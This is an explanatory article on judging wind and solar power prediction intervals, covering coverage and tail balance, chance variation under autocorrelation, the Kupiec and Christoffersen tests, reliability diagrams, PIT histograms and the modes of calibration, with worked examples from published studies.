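# How to judge prediction intervals for wind and solar power: coverage, sharpness and scoring rules

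## What a prediction interval for wind or solar output states

A prediction interval is a range of values together with the probability, in the forecaster's judgement, that the outcome will fall inside it. Forecasters issue these intervals for wind and solar power because output depends on the weather, which nobody can predict exactly, and users need to know how far off a single best guess might be. A grid operator, for instance, uses the range of plausible outcomes to decide how much backup power to hold in reserve.

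At 11 a.m., the forecaster for a wind farm rated at 100 MW might issue a 90% prediction interval of 20 to 60 MW for noon the next day. This means the forecaster puts the probability that output will be between 20 and 60 MW at 90%. If the interval is central, as most are, the forecaster also puts the probability at 5% each for output below 20 MW and output above 60 MW. The midpoint, 40 MW, need not be the best guess. The interval also doesn't show whether a miss would be by 1 MW or by 30, or whether a miss at noon makes another at one o'clock more likely.

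Each end of the interval is a quantile forecast, a value that the output should fall below with a stated probability. Here 20 MW is the 5% quantile and 60 MW is the 95% quantile. The nominal level, 90%, is the share of outcomes that such intervals are meant to contain. The lead time, from when the interval is issued to the time it forecasts, is 25 hours. Dividing output by rated capacity gives the capacity factor, which makes farms of different sizes comparable. In these units, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6.

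| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| y | the output that actually occurs | unknown until tomorrow |
| q(τ) | quantile forecast at level τ | q(0.05) = 20 MW, q(0.95) = 60 MW |
| 1 − α | nominal level of an interval | 0.9, so α = 0.1 |
| l, u | lower and upper end of a central interval, equal to q(α/2) and q(1 − α/2) | 20 MW, 60 MW |
| F(x) | forecast probability that the output is x or less | F(20) = 0.05, F(60) = 0.95 |

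Practitioners often label quantiles with the letter P. For each forecast, Elia's *Wind power production estimation and forecast on Belgian grid (Historical)*, a public dataset from the Belgian grid operator, lists a P10 and a P90, which together form a central 80% interval. The label P90 can mislead, because lenders who finance wind and solar plants commonly use it for the output that a plant should exceed with 90% probability, which is the 10% quantile.

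The function F in the last row is the full predictive distribution, which gives every quantile and every interval. In practice, forecasters approximate it with a list of quantiles. Entrants in a 2024 contest were asked for nine, from 10% to 90%, for each half-hour of the following day (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025, *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*). A forecaster who gives the full distribution also avoids having to choose a level for a single interval. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007) point out in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* that 90% intervals can be embarrassingly wide, while the outcome is as likely to fall outside a 50% interval as inside it. They cite 75 to 85% as a usual compromise, and then suggest forecasting the whole distribution instead.

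### Why one miss proves little

Suppose the farm produces 12 MW at noon. A point forecast of 40 MW would have been plainly wrong. The interval may still be sound even though 12 MW falls outside it, because its forecaster allowed for such an outcome one time in ten. Pinson and colleagues conclude that nobody can call an individual probabilistic forecast incorrect unless the forecaster gave the outcome zero probability.

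A single miss is some evidence that a forecaster is overconfident, but it takes many forecasts to tell an overconfident forecaster from a sound one. Suppose a sound forecaster's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, while an overconfident forecaster's contain only 70%. The overconfident forecaster is three times as likely to miss on a given day, but still hits on most days. The sound forecaster also has a 65% chance of missing at least once over ten independent noons (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

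Tomorrow noon happens only once, however, so an evaluator has to pool hours with different weather and different intervals. This evaluates the forecasting method, not any single interval. Pooling is complicated for wind and solar power because the hours are neither alike nor independent of one another.

### What is peculiar about wind and solar output

Output cannot fall below zero or, for practical purposes, rise above capacity. The bell curve, the default in much of statistics, has neither limit. With a mean of 5 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, it gives a 90% interval from about −11 to 21 MW. In *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting*, Pierrot and Pinson (2020) found that a model of the bell-curve type predicted outputs below zero and above capacity at the Danish offshore farm Anholt, and they had to cut the predictions back to the possible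 range.

Within the limits, the distribution is lopsided. Pinson and colleagues sorted about two years of point predictions for Klim, a 21 MW wind farm in Denmark, by size. Half were below 16% of capacity and a tenth were below 1.5%, while the top tenth ranged from 53% to 95%. When the predicted power is very low, most of the possible outcomes are close to zero, with a long thin tail of higher values. The mean is then well above the median, and a central interval with a low nominal level may not contain the point forecast if that forecast is the mean.

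The distribution of wind output has a spike at zero, because turbines stand still in light wind, and another near full power. *Optimal trading policies for wind energy producer*, a 2016 paper on three wind plants, leaves the zero spike out of its histograms of their output. The spikes complicate the definition of a quantile. If the chance of no output is 20%, there is no value that output has exactly a 5% chance of falling below. The usual convention, which Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025) follow in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, defines the quantile as the smallest value x for which F(x) reaches the chosen level. The 5%, 10% and 20% quantiles are then all zero, and no outcome can fall below them.

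Any forecaster can correctly predict that a solar plant will produce nothing at night, so evaluators drop the dark hours, but their rules differ. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, keep the hours when the sun is above the horizon. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) keeps only the hours when the sun is at least five degrees above the horizon, which excludes the faint output around dawn and dusk. Mayer and colleagues also remove daytime readings of zero, which they treat as signs of a fault or maintenance. Anyone can apply the first two rules in advance from the calendar. The third depends on the measured output, so it limits the test to hours when the plant turned out to be working, which the user of a forecast can't know in advance.

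How uncertain the output is depends on the weather, and for wind the link is the power curve, the relation between wind speed and power. Mitra, Lakhal and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Regime Statistical Framework for Wind-Power Distributions*, give the figures for one turbine of about 2,800 kW. It starts at a wind speed of 3.8 metres per second, reaches full power at about 9 and shuts down at about 15. In between, power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed until the turbine's controls hold it near the maximum. Now let the wind forecast be uncertain by 1 metre per second either way. On an idealised cubic curve through those figures:

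- at 5 metres per second, output could lie anywhere from about 250 to 830 kW;
- at 8, from about 1,320 to 2,800 kW;
- at 11, close to full power throughout.

Near the shutdown speed, the turbine may deliver nearly full power or none, and a single interval cannot represent two separate clusters of outcomes. The uncertainty of solar output also varies with the weather. At a small plant in Porto, Khan and colleagues found a typical error of 10.3% of capacity in clear hours and 14.6% in overcast ones.

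Errors also come in runs, so misses cluster. A weather model that predicts a front's arrival three hours too late, for example, will be wrong for several hours in a row. *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019), by the expert group of the International Energy Agency's wind programme, estimates that weather stays correlated over three to four days. A continuous trial therefore needs 90 to 120 days, or over 2,000 hourly forecasts, to provide the equivalent of 30 independent cases, the group's rule-of-thumb minimum. Thirty cases still seem few for judging 90% intervals, since a sound forecaster would miss only about three times.

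In some hours, something other than the weather determines the output. During the 2024 contest, a fault in the export cable restricted Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW British offshore wind farm, and its operator issued 64 notices about the changing limit. On 23 March the farm stopped for seven hours because wholesale prices had turned negative. Browell and colleagues report that no contestant predicted the stoppage and that negative prices affected 37 hours of the contest in all. In those hours, an excellent forecast of what the wind could have produced might still have missed the metered output by hundreds of megawatts.

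An evaluator has to settle whether the forecast concerns possible output or delivered output, and the records do not always separate the two. Elia flags the quarter-hours in which it asked a wind farm to reduce production (curtailment), but publishes nothing about reductions at the owner's own request. Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, studied all the Belgian offshore farms and could filter out only the flagged reductions. To remove the others approximately, they grouped their training data by wind speed and deleted the lowest 5% of outputs in each group. This crude method will also delete some hours in which output was low because the actual wind was weaker than the weather data indicated, and those hours belong in the lower tail that an interval should describe.

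### How forecasters make intervals

Quantile regression fits a model directly to a chosen quantile, such as the 5% quantile, by penalizing predictions that are too high and those that are too low unequally. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) notes that the stated coverage holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the form of the model is right.

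Prediction intervals can also come from weather ensembles. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model 51 times from slightly different initial conditions, and a forecaster converts each run into power. *Probabilistic solar forecasting* (Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz, 2023) explains how to read the sorted results as quantiles. The range from the lowest to the highest of m runs is an interval with a nominal level of (m − 1)/(m + 1), or 96% for 51 runs. But a raw ensemble tends to be biased and to have a spread that doesn't match the actual uncertainty. Mayer and colleagues tried seven statistical corrections at seven Hungarian solar plants, and all seven improved on the raw ensemble.

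A forecaster can also build an interval with less computation by taking a point forecast and adding the errors that similar forecasts made in the past. In a closely related method, the analogue ensemble, a computer searches an archive for past forecasts that resemble today's and uses the outcomes that followed them as the new forecast.

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals produced by any method. Forecasters set aside a calibration period, measure how far each outcome fell outside or inside its interval, and find the margin that would have made the intervals contain the desired share of outcomes. They then widen or narrow each new interval by this margin at both ends. For a 16 kW plant in Porto, Khan and colleagues' 80% intervals contained only 64.5% of outcomes; a margin of 0.32 kW raised this to 81.7%. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the calibration hours and the new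 hours are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave the probabilities unchanged. Seasons and weather regimes break that condition. The basic version also adds the same margin on a clear day as on a stormy one, so Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, give more weight to calibration hours that resemble the hour ahead.

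### Two simple references

An interval method has to outperform a reference method, and evaluators mostly use two that need no weather forecast. Climatology always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes. For solar power, evaluators usually calculate this distribution separately for each hour of the day, and often for each month, because a single distribution for noon and dusk would be far too easy to beat. Persistence assumes that the latest observed output will continue. Pierrot and Pinson turn this forecast into a distribution by adding its 20 most recent errors to the latest value.

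For solar power a day ahead, a persistence forecast repeats the output at the same hour of an earlier day. Smart persistence instead carries over the ratio of actual to clear-sky output, which accounts for the sun's changing position. At 11 o'clock this morning, today's noon output isn't known yet, so a fair reference forecast for noon tomorrow has to go back 48 hours from that time, as Khan and colleagues do, rather than 24.

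The choice of reference forecast affects how good a forecast looks. In Porto the best model had a typical error of 11.6% of capacity, against 22.7% for smart persistence and 17.4% for climatology, so it cut the error by 49% or 33% depending on the reference. Those figures are for point forecasts, but interval forecasts have the same problem, and a literature review in *Benchmark Probabilistic Solar Forecasts* found that solar researchers use widely varying references. At very short lead times, persistence becomes the harder reference to beat. Ten minutes ahead at Anholt, its typical error was 3.3% of capacity, compared with 2.7% for the best model that Pierrot and Pinson tested.

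## Coverage and coverage error

The simplest check on a set of prediction intervals is to count how many outcomes fell inside them. For N hours, with output yₜ and interval ends lₜ and uₜ in hour t:

empirical coverage = (1/N) Σ 1{lₜ ≤ yₜ ≤ uₜ}

coverage error = empirical coverage − (1 − α)

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. If 830 of 1,000 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, empirical coverage is 83% and the coverage error is −7 percentage points. Engineering papers usually call empirical coverage PICP, for "prediction interval coverage probability".

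Published forecasts can have larger errors than that. In *CoCopula*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2026) checked day-ahead forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory for the solar fleets of three American grid regions. The 90% intervals contained 81% of outcomes in two regions and 75% in the third. They also built fleet intervals by adding up forecasts for single plants as if the plants' errors were independent. Those intervals contained between 13% and 26% of outcomes, because plants in the same region share weather and their errors don't cancel. Each figure is an unweighted average of weekly coverages, so a daylight hour counts more in December, when there are fewer of them, than in July.

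An evaluator can make the same count for a single quantile forecast:

share below = (1/N) Σ 1{yₜ < qₜ(τ)}

quantile error = share below − τ

A positive quantile error means that the quantile forecasts were too high. Pinson and colleagues use the opposite sign in their 2007 report and call the result bias. Where 59.1% of outcomes fell below the 60% quantile, they give a bias of +0.9%. Readers comparing papers need to check which sign convention each one uses.

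### Why both ends need checking

Suppose 9% of outcomes fall below a set of 90% intervals and 1% fall above. Coverage is 90%, so the coverage error is zero. But 9% of outcomes fall below the lower end, which is the 5% quantile, and 99% fall below the upper end, which is the 95% quantile. Both rates are four percentage points above their nominal levels, so the intervals are too high. An operator who holds enough reserve to cover output down to the lower end expects to fall short in 5% of hours but falls short in 9%.

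The coverage error equals the upper quantile's error minus the lower quantile's error (as long as no outcome lands exactly on the interval's upper end), so two errors of the same size and sign cancel. Averaging the quantile errors can instead hide a coverage error. In an example from Pinson and colleagues, the low quantiles were slightly too high and the high ones slightly too low, which made the intervals too narrow, yet the average error over all quantiles was close to zero. They conclude that an evaluator has to verify both quantiles of an interval, whatever its coverage.

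In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) propose measuring the imbalance by "tail bias", the share of outcomes above the interval minus the share below. In the example, it is −8 points. Tail bias and coverage error together determine the share of outcomes that miss on each side. In five years of German electricity prices, conformal intervals had good coverage, especially at the 96% and 98% levels, but a marked tail imbalance. The method uses an equal margin at both ends, which controls how many outcomes fall outside the interval but not on which side. A variant that took the sign of past errors into account had only slightly less imbalance.

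The mechanism depends only on a lopsided distribution, so it can affect wind output as well as prices. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, reproduced it with simulated data that had a long lower tail. Standard 90% intervals kept their total coverage but had too many misses below and too few above. When a wind forecast is low, the long tail points upwards, so the excess misses should lie above the interval. Cuonzo and Deliu correct the imbalance by calibrating each end of the interval separately at its own miss rate, such as 5%. If the data are exchangeable, this guarantees the miss rate in each tail as well as the total coverage, but it makes the intervals slightly wider. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* also calibrates the two tails separately, for solar irradiance and wind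 speed, after dividing each error by the model's estimate of the uncertainty for that hour.

In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) measured how much energy fell above and below the prediction intervals for wind output at two British wind farms, Kelmarsh and Penmanshiel. In hours when the wind turned out to be 11 metres per second or more, 90 to 94% of the missed energy in the day-ahead test lay above the upper end. Grouping hours by the wind that occurred produces some of this imbalance, because windy hours include many in which the wind exceeded its forecast. Even a perfect forecaster would miss mostly on the high side in those hours. To show a fault in the intervals, an evaluator has to group the hours by something the forecaster knew in advance.

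The spike at zero can also raise a correct forecast's coverage above the stated level. When the chance of no output is 20%, the correct 5% quantile is zero. No outcome can fall below it, so the correct 90% interval contains 95% of outcomes. If a fifth of all hours are like this, a perfect forecaster's coverage is 91% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 95), and the lower end of the interval seems to be at fault even though it is correct. The evaluator can allow for this by calculating both the share of outcomes strictly below the quantile and the share at or below it. For a correct quantile forecast, the stated level lies between the two shares, apart from chance.

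### How much of a coverage error can be chance

Even a sound forecaster's 90% intervals will rarely contain exactly 90% of the outcomes in a finite test. If the N hours are independent and each outcome has probability p of falling inside its interval, the standard error of the coverage is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.9 and N = 1,000, this is 0.95 percentage points, so coverage between about 88% and 92% is unremarkable.

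Misses cluster, however, so 1,000 consecutive hours contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between a hit or miss in one hour and a hit or miss in the next. If the correlation between hours k apart is ρᵏ, then for a long record

effective sample size ≈ N × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/effective sample size). For 1,000 hours and 90% intervals, this gives:

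| Autocorrelation ρ of the hit-or-miss series | Effective number of hours | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 0.5 | 333 | 1.6 points |
| 0.7 | 176 | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 53 | 4.1 points |

In the bottom row, where ρ = 0.9, runs of misses average 11 hours and runs of hits average 100, so six weeks of data contain only about nine runs of misses. Three more or fewer would change the coverage by more than three points. At this ρ, the 9% and 1% split in the earlier example would not be convincing evidence either, because the standard error of a 5% tail share would be 3 points and each share deviates from 5% by only 4.

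The formula assumes that the chance of a hit is the same throughout and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each hour. The second assumption holds exactly if the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous hour was a miss. It fails if the correlation rises again after 24 hours, as it may when a solar forecast is regularly wrong at sunrise. The relevant ρ is that of the hits and misses, which is usually lower than that of the forecast errors.

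An evaluator who doubts the assumption can avoid it by dividing the record into blocks of a week or more, long enough that the weather in one block is nearly unrelated to the weather in the next. The standard deviation of the blocks' coverages, divided by the square root of the number of blocks, estimates the standard error. This estimate is rough if there are only a handful of blocks.

Clustering makes coverage noisier but doesn't raise or lower it on average. Marzban, Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* for a related tool, the rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls into each gap between the sorted members of an ensemble. They find that correlation in time contributes only to the histogram's sampling variability.

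These standard errors help in judging which published differences are too large to be chance. At Kelmarsh, Somers tested six models on roughly 5,700 half-hours each, and their uncorrected day-ahead 90% intervals contained between 83% and 92% of outcomes. If ρ were 0.9 from one half-hour to the next, the standard error would be 1.7 percentage points. The model at 83% would still clearly have too little coverage, but the two at 92% could not be distinguished from models with correct coverage.

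### The tests of Kupiec and Christoffersen

Economists have turned this reasoning into formal tests. Paul Kupiec published one in 1995 for checking banks' forecasts of their trading losses. It asks whether the total number of misses is compatible with the stated rate α, a property known as correct unconditional coverage. With n misses in N hours and an observed miss rate m = n/N, the test statistic is

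LR = 2 [n ln(m/α) + (N − n) ln((1 − m)/(1 − α))]

The likelihood ratio (LR) statistic compares how probable the record is at the observed miss rate with how probable it is at the stated one. If the true miss rate equals the stated one and the hours are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 120 misses in 1,000 hours instead of the expected 100, LR is 4.2 and the test rejects the stated rate. Applying the same test to each end of the interval, with a stated miss rate of α/2, would detect the 9% and 1% split.

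Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen added a test of independence, which compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. If 30 of 100 misses in 1,000 hours come directly after another miss, the miss rate is 30% after a miss and about 8% after a hit. The likelihood-ratio statistic for two separate rates against one common rate is 36, well above the threshold of 3.84 used before, so the test rejects independence. Adding the Kupiec and independence statistics gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a threshold of 5.99.

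Pinson and colleagues argue against using these tests for wind power. Christoffersen designed his for forecasts one step ahead, where the forecaster sees each outcome before issuing the next interval. The forecaster can then react to misses, so a run of them indicates a fault. A day-ahead forecaster can't react in time, because at 11 a.m. they issue an interval for noon tomorrow, and an hour later one for 1 p.m. tomorrow. If a front slows down overnight, the two intervals may both miss, and nobody could have known this when issuing either. The independence test would reject a perfect forecaster for such runs.

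Correlation also makes Kupiec's test unreliable, because the threshold of 3.84 assumes independent hours. If the 1,000 hours with 120 misses carry only as much information as 53 independent hours, the effective LR is 19 times smaller, at about 0.2. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) presents modified tests for ensembles that account for the correlation. It finds that the classical test is effectively valid only at a lead time of one step.

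For day-ahead forecasts, an evaluator can come close to the one-step case by testing each hour of the day separately. When the forecaster issues Wednesday's noon interval at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, Monday's noon outcome is known and Tuesday's is nearly known. If the forecaster makes full use of past data, hits should then be almost independent from one day to the next. However, testing each hour separately reduces the sample size. A year has 365 noons, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

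Pinson and colleagues' other objection is to the tests' logic, and it would hold even if the hours were independent. Both tests start from the hypothesis that the method is reliable. Failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't establish it, because there may be too little data. With 53 independent hours, a forecaster whose true coverage is 85% passes Kupiec's test about five times in six. With 100,000, the test would reject a forecaster whose observed coverage was 89.8%, an error few users would care about.

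An evaluator can support the claim that a method is reliable by rejecting the hypothesis that it is unreliable. The evaluator must first decide how large a coverage error is acceptable. If the tolerance for a 90% prediction interval is three percentage points either way, the evaluator can accept the method when a confidence interval for its true coverage lies entirely between 87% and 93%. A thousand independent hours are enough for this if the observed coverage is close to 90%. With a standard error of 4 points, the confidence interval would be too wide to fit within that range whatever the observed coverage, and the evaluator would have to collect more data.

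### Reliability diagrams and consistency bars

A reliability diagram shows the calibration of all the quantiles at once. For each quantile level, it plots the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast against the stated level, so a perfectly calibrated method gives points on the diagonal. If the forecasts are too high at every level, the points lie above the diagonal. If the intervals are too narrow, the points lie above it at low levels and below it at high levels, because too many outcomes fall outside the intervals at both ends.

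It is hard to judge by eye whether a point is too far from the diagonal to be explained by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, therefore add consistency bars. They simulate many records in which the forecast probabilities are correct, and calculate the observed shares in each. The bar at each probability level spans the range that contains, say, 90% of the simulated shares for that level. A reliable forecaster would seldom produce a point outside its bar.

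These bars are too short if the artificial records treat the hours as independent when they are not. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for nonparametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show how to build the correlation in. They start from the probability that each forecast gave to an output no higher than the one that occurred, Fₜ(yₜ). Over many hours, a reliable forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, though a high value in one hour may make a high value in the next more likely. The method then has three steps:

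- convert the values to a bell-curve scale and estimate how strongly they vary at slow and fast rhythms;
- generate artificial series with the same rhythms that are reliable by construction;
- count the share of each series that falls below each quantile, and take the middle 90% of these shares as the bar.

The method was tested on 1,000 simulated records, each 400 steps long, from a perfectly reliable forecaster. When the correlation was about 0.74 between consecutive steps and faded steadily over longer gaps, 90% bars that assumed independence contained the observed share only 54 to 67% of the time, depending on the quantile. When the correlation also rose and fell in a 12-step cycle, they contained it 45 to 60% of the time. An evaluator using those bars would wrongly fault the perfect forecaster at a given quantile in a third to more than half of all tests. Bars that allowed for the correlation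 contained the share roughly 87 to 91% of the time, provided the evaluator chose a sensible limit on how far back the correlation reached.

The difference affected the verdict on real forecasts, made 42 hours ahead for all the wind farms of western Denmark (about 2.5 GW in total) in three periods of 2006 and 2007. By eye, the middle quantiles looked wrong in two of the periods. With the bars, only one period gave clear evidence of a fault, at quantiles from 10% to 55%. Chance could explain the deviations in the other. The longest period had the widest bars, despite having 800 forecasts against 600 in each of the others, because its correlation was stronger.

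The logical objection to the tests also applies to consistency bars, since a point inside its bar shows only that the data are compatible with a reliable forecaster. But the width of a bar does show how weak the data are. If a bar runs from 80% to 97%, the test could not have detected an error of a few points. Each bar also applies to only one quantile, so a diagram with 18 quantiles has 18 points that could fall outside their bars even if the forecaster is reliable, although neighbouring points tend to fall outside together.

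### Well-covered forecasts that say little

A forecaster can get the coverage right without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals for a 100 MW farm. In 90% of hours, chosen at random, the interval is 0 to 100 MW. In another 5% it lies entirely above capacity, and in the last 5% entirely below zero. In the long run, 90% of outcomes fall inside the interval, 5% below it and 5% above it, so the coverage is correct at both ends even though every interval is worthless.

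Real methods can come close to this. In the two British tests, Somers found that day-ahead intervals based on persistence contained 89% and 92% of outcomes, almost exactly as intended. But they averaged 1.09 and 1.34 times the farms' capacity in width, which is wider than the whole range of possible output. The intervals of TabPFN, a pre-trained machine-learning model, had nearly the same coverage, 90% and 92%, but averaged 0.43 and 0.52 times capacity in width.

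Climatology is the standard example of a forecast that is reliable but uninformative. In a 2010 paper, Pinson and colleagues took almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds from Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm, and used the distribution of those speeds as the forecast for every hour. The points of its reliability diagram lie exactly on the diagonal by construction. But the forecast is the same in a calm and in a gale, and its misses come in long runs because a windy hour usually follows another windy hour.

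Coverage pools all the hours, so it can't distinguish climatology from a forecast that follows the weather. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, notes that a flat rank histogram is likewise necessary for reliability but doesn't prove it. He suggests sorting the forecasts into groups and checking each group separately. If an evaluator grouped the hours by a weather model's predicted wind speed, climatology would fail the check, because far more than 5% of the outcomes in the windiest group would lie above the interval's upper end.

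## Calibration overall and in each situation

Counting how often the measured power falls inside a 90% interval tests only the 5% and 95% quantiles of the forecast, and it pools all the hours. The quantiles in between may still be wrong, and the intervals may be too narrow in some kinds of weather and too wide in others.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give an example of faulty middle quantiles. They tested three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm in the north-western United States. One, an autoregressive model, predicts each speed from the most recent ones and describes the uncertainty with a bell curve. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, closer to the nominal level than those of the other two methods. But its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, the largest error of the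 three. If two-hour-ahead forecasts are sound, a hit or miss can be correlated only with those in the adjacent hours, which limits the standard error to about 1 percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The gap would arise if the errors were mostly small but occasionally large, because a bell curve fitted to such errors is too wide in the middle.

### The PIT histogram

To test every quantile at once, an evaluator can plot a histogram of Fₜ(yₜ), the forecast probability of an output no higher than the one that occurred. This value, from which the consistency bars for correlated hours also start, is called the probability integral transform (PIT). An output at the lower end of a 90% interval has a PIT of 0.05, and one at the upper end has a PIT of 0.95. If the forecasts are right, the histogram is flat. (A reliability diagram plots the same values cumulatively.)

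Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars adequate. With 20, each bar should contain 5% of the hours. The middle 18 bars together give the coverage of the 90% interval, and the middle 10 give that of the 50% interval. The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong:

- a U shape means that too many outcomes fell in the tails, usually because the forecast distributions are too narrow;
- a hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide;
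- a slope means bias, with the tall bars on the left if the forecasts are too high and on the right if they are too low.

A U shape can also come from intervals of the right width. Suppose a forecaster gets the spread right but centres the distribution one standard deviation too high on half the days and one too low on the others. The histogram is then U-shaped, and the 90% intervals contain only 74% of outcomes. Widening the intervals would restore the coverage, but it is better to find out what distinguishes the two kinds of day.

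The spike at zero output distorts the PIT histogram. If a forecast gives a 20% chance of no output, the PIT can't be lower than 0.2, so even a perfect forecaster's histogram has a gap at the left. Evaluators usually fill the gap by replacing the PIT of each zero-output hour with a random number between 0 and the forecast probability of zero output.

A PIT histogram can be nearly flat overall even when the forecasts are poorly calibrated at certain hours. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (2026) reports that the cumulative PIT values of its solar forecasts were never more than 0.042 from the diagonal. But the fit was worse in the last hours of daylight, when the whole distribution narrows towards zero as sunset approaches.

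### Different forecasters with the same histogram

Gneiting and colleagues devised a thought experiment to show how much a flat histogram can hide. Each day has its own mean μ, a random number from N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome is a random number from N(μ, 1). Here μ stands for everything that anyone could know in advance, such as the wind speed that a weather model predicts. Three forecasters issue distributions for the outcome:

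- the ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1), which gives a 90% interval of μ ± 1.64;
- the climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, N(0, 2), which gives a 90% interval of ±2.33;
- the unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 at random.

Over 10,000 simulated days, their 90% intervals contained 90.0%, 90.7% and 90.1% of outcomes, and all three histograms were essentially flat. The differences appear only when an evaluator separates the days by μ:

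| Mean of the day, μ | Coverage of the ideal 90% interval | Coverage of the climatological 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 90% | 25% |

On a day with μ = 2, the outcome has a 37% chance of exceeding 2.33, because that is only 0.33 above its mean. The interval is needlessly wide on the many days with μ near zero, and this makes up for the misses in the overall coverage. An operator who relied on the climatological intervals would find them failing on the windiest and calmest days.

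The unfocused forecaster's fault is harder to detect. When τ is +1, about 9% of outcomes fall below the 90% interval and 1% above it. When τ is −1, the proportions are reversed. Coverage is exactly 90% in both groups, so an evaluator would have to separate the groups and check each end of the interval separately.

A fourth forecaster in the paper comes from an earlier example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. This forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the standard deviation 30% too large. Every forecast is wrong, but the two biased students together produce a U shape in the PIT histogram and the third produces a hump, which nearly cancel. The cumulative PIT values stay within 0.0032 of the diagonal.

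### Three modes of calibration

To describe what these forecasters get right, Gneiting and colleagues define three modes of calibration. Gₜ is the true distribution on day t, which nobody observes, and each condition concerns the average over T days as T grows:

- **Probabilistic calibration:** (1/T) Σ Gₜ(qₜ(τ)) → τ for every level τ. On average, outcomes fall below each quantile forecast as often as stated. This is essentially the same as a flat PIT histogram.
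- **Exceedance calibration:** (1/T) Σ Gₜ⁻¹(Fₜ(x)) → x for every value x. Suppose the forecast probability of a wind speed of x or less is 30%. Find the speed that truly had a 30% chance of not being exceeded that day. Over all days, the speeds found in this way must average x.
- **Marginal calibration:** (1/T) Σ Fₜ(x) and (1/T) Σ Gₜ(x) approach the same limit for every x. The average of all the forecast distributions matches the long-run distribution of outcomes.

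No mode implies another, as two more invented forecasters help to show:

| Forecaster | Distribution issued | Probabilistic | Exceedance | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | yes | no | yes |
| Unfocused | mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1) | yes | no | no |
| Mean-biased | N(μ + τ, 1) | no | yes | no |
| Sign-biased | N(−μ, 1) | no | yes | yes |

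The sign-biased forecaster predicts strong wind when calm is coming, and vice versa. Its forecasts still average out to the correct climate, but its 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes. An evaluator can test marginal calibration by comparing the average forecast distribution with the distribution of outcomes. Exceedance calibration, the only mode that the climatological forecaster fails, has no obvious test on real data because it requires knowing the true distribution for each day.

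A stricter requirement, which Gneiting and colleagues call complete calibration, is that forecasts be calibrated in every subset of days as well as overall. A weaker version groups the days by the forecast itself. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call a forecast auto-calibrated if the outcomes on all days with the same forecast follow the forecast distribution. Climatology meets even this requirement, because it always gives the same forecast and the outcomes follow that distribution overall. In their terms, it is ideal relative to an empty set of information. Grouping the outcomes by predicted wind speed would still show that it is miscalibrated within those groups.

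### Night hours

For solar power, the most obvious grouping is day and night. Suppose half of all hours are dark and the forecaster correctly issues an interval of zero to zero for each of them. Every dark hour is a hit, so

overall coverage = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × daytime coverage

and 90% overall means only 80% by day. In a winter month with 16 dark hours a day, it would mean 70%. Conformal prediction can build this error into the intervals themselves. If a forecaster chooses the margin that gives 90% coverage over all hours, and the nights are all hits, the margin will be too small for the days.

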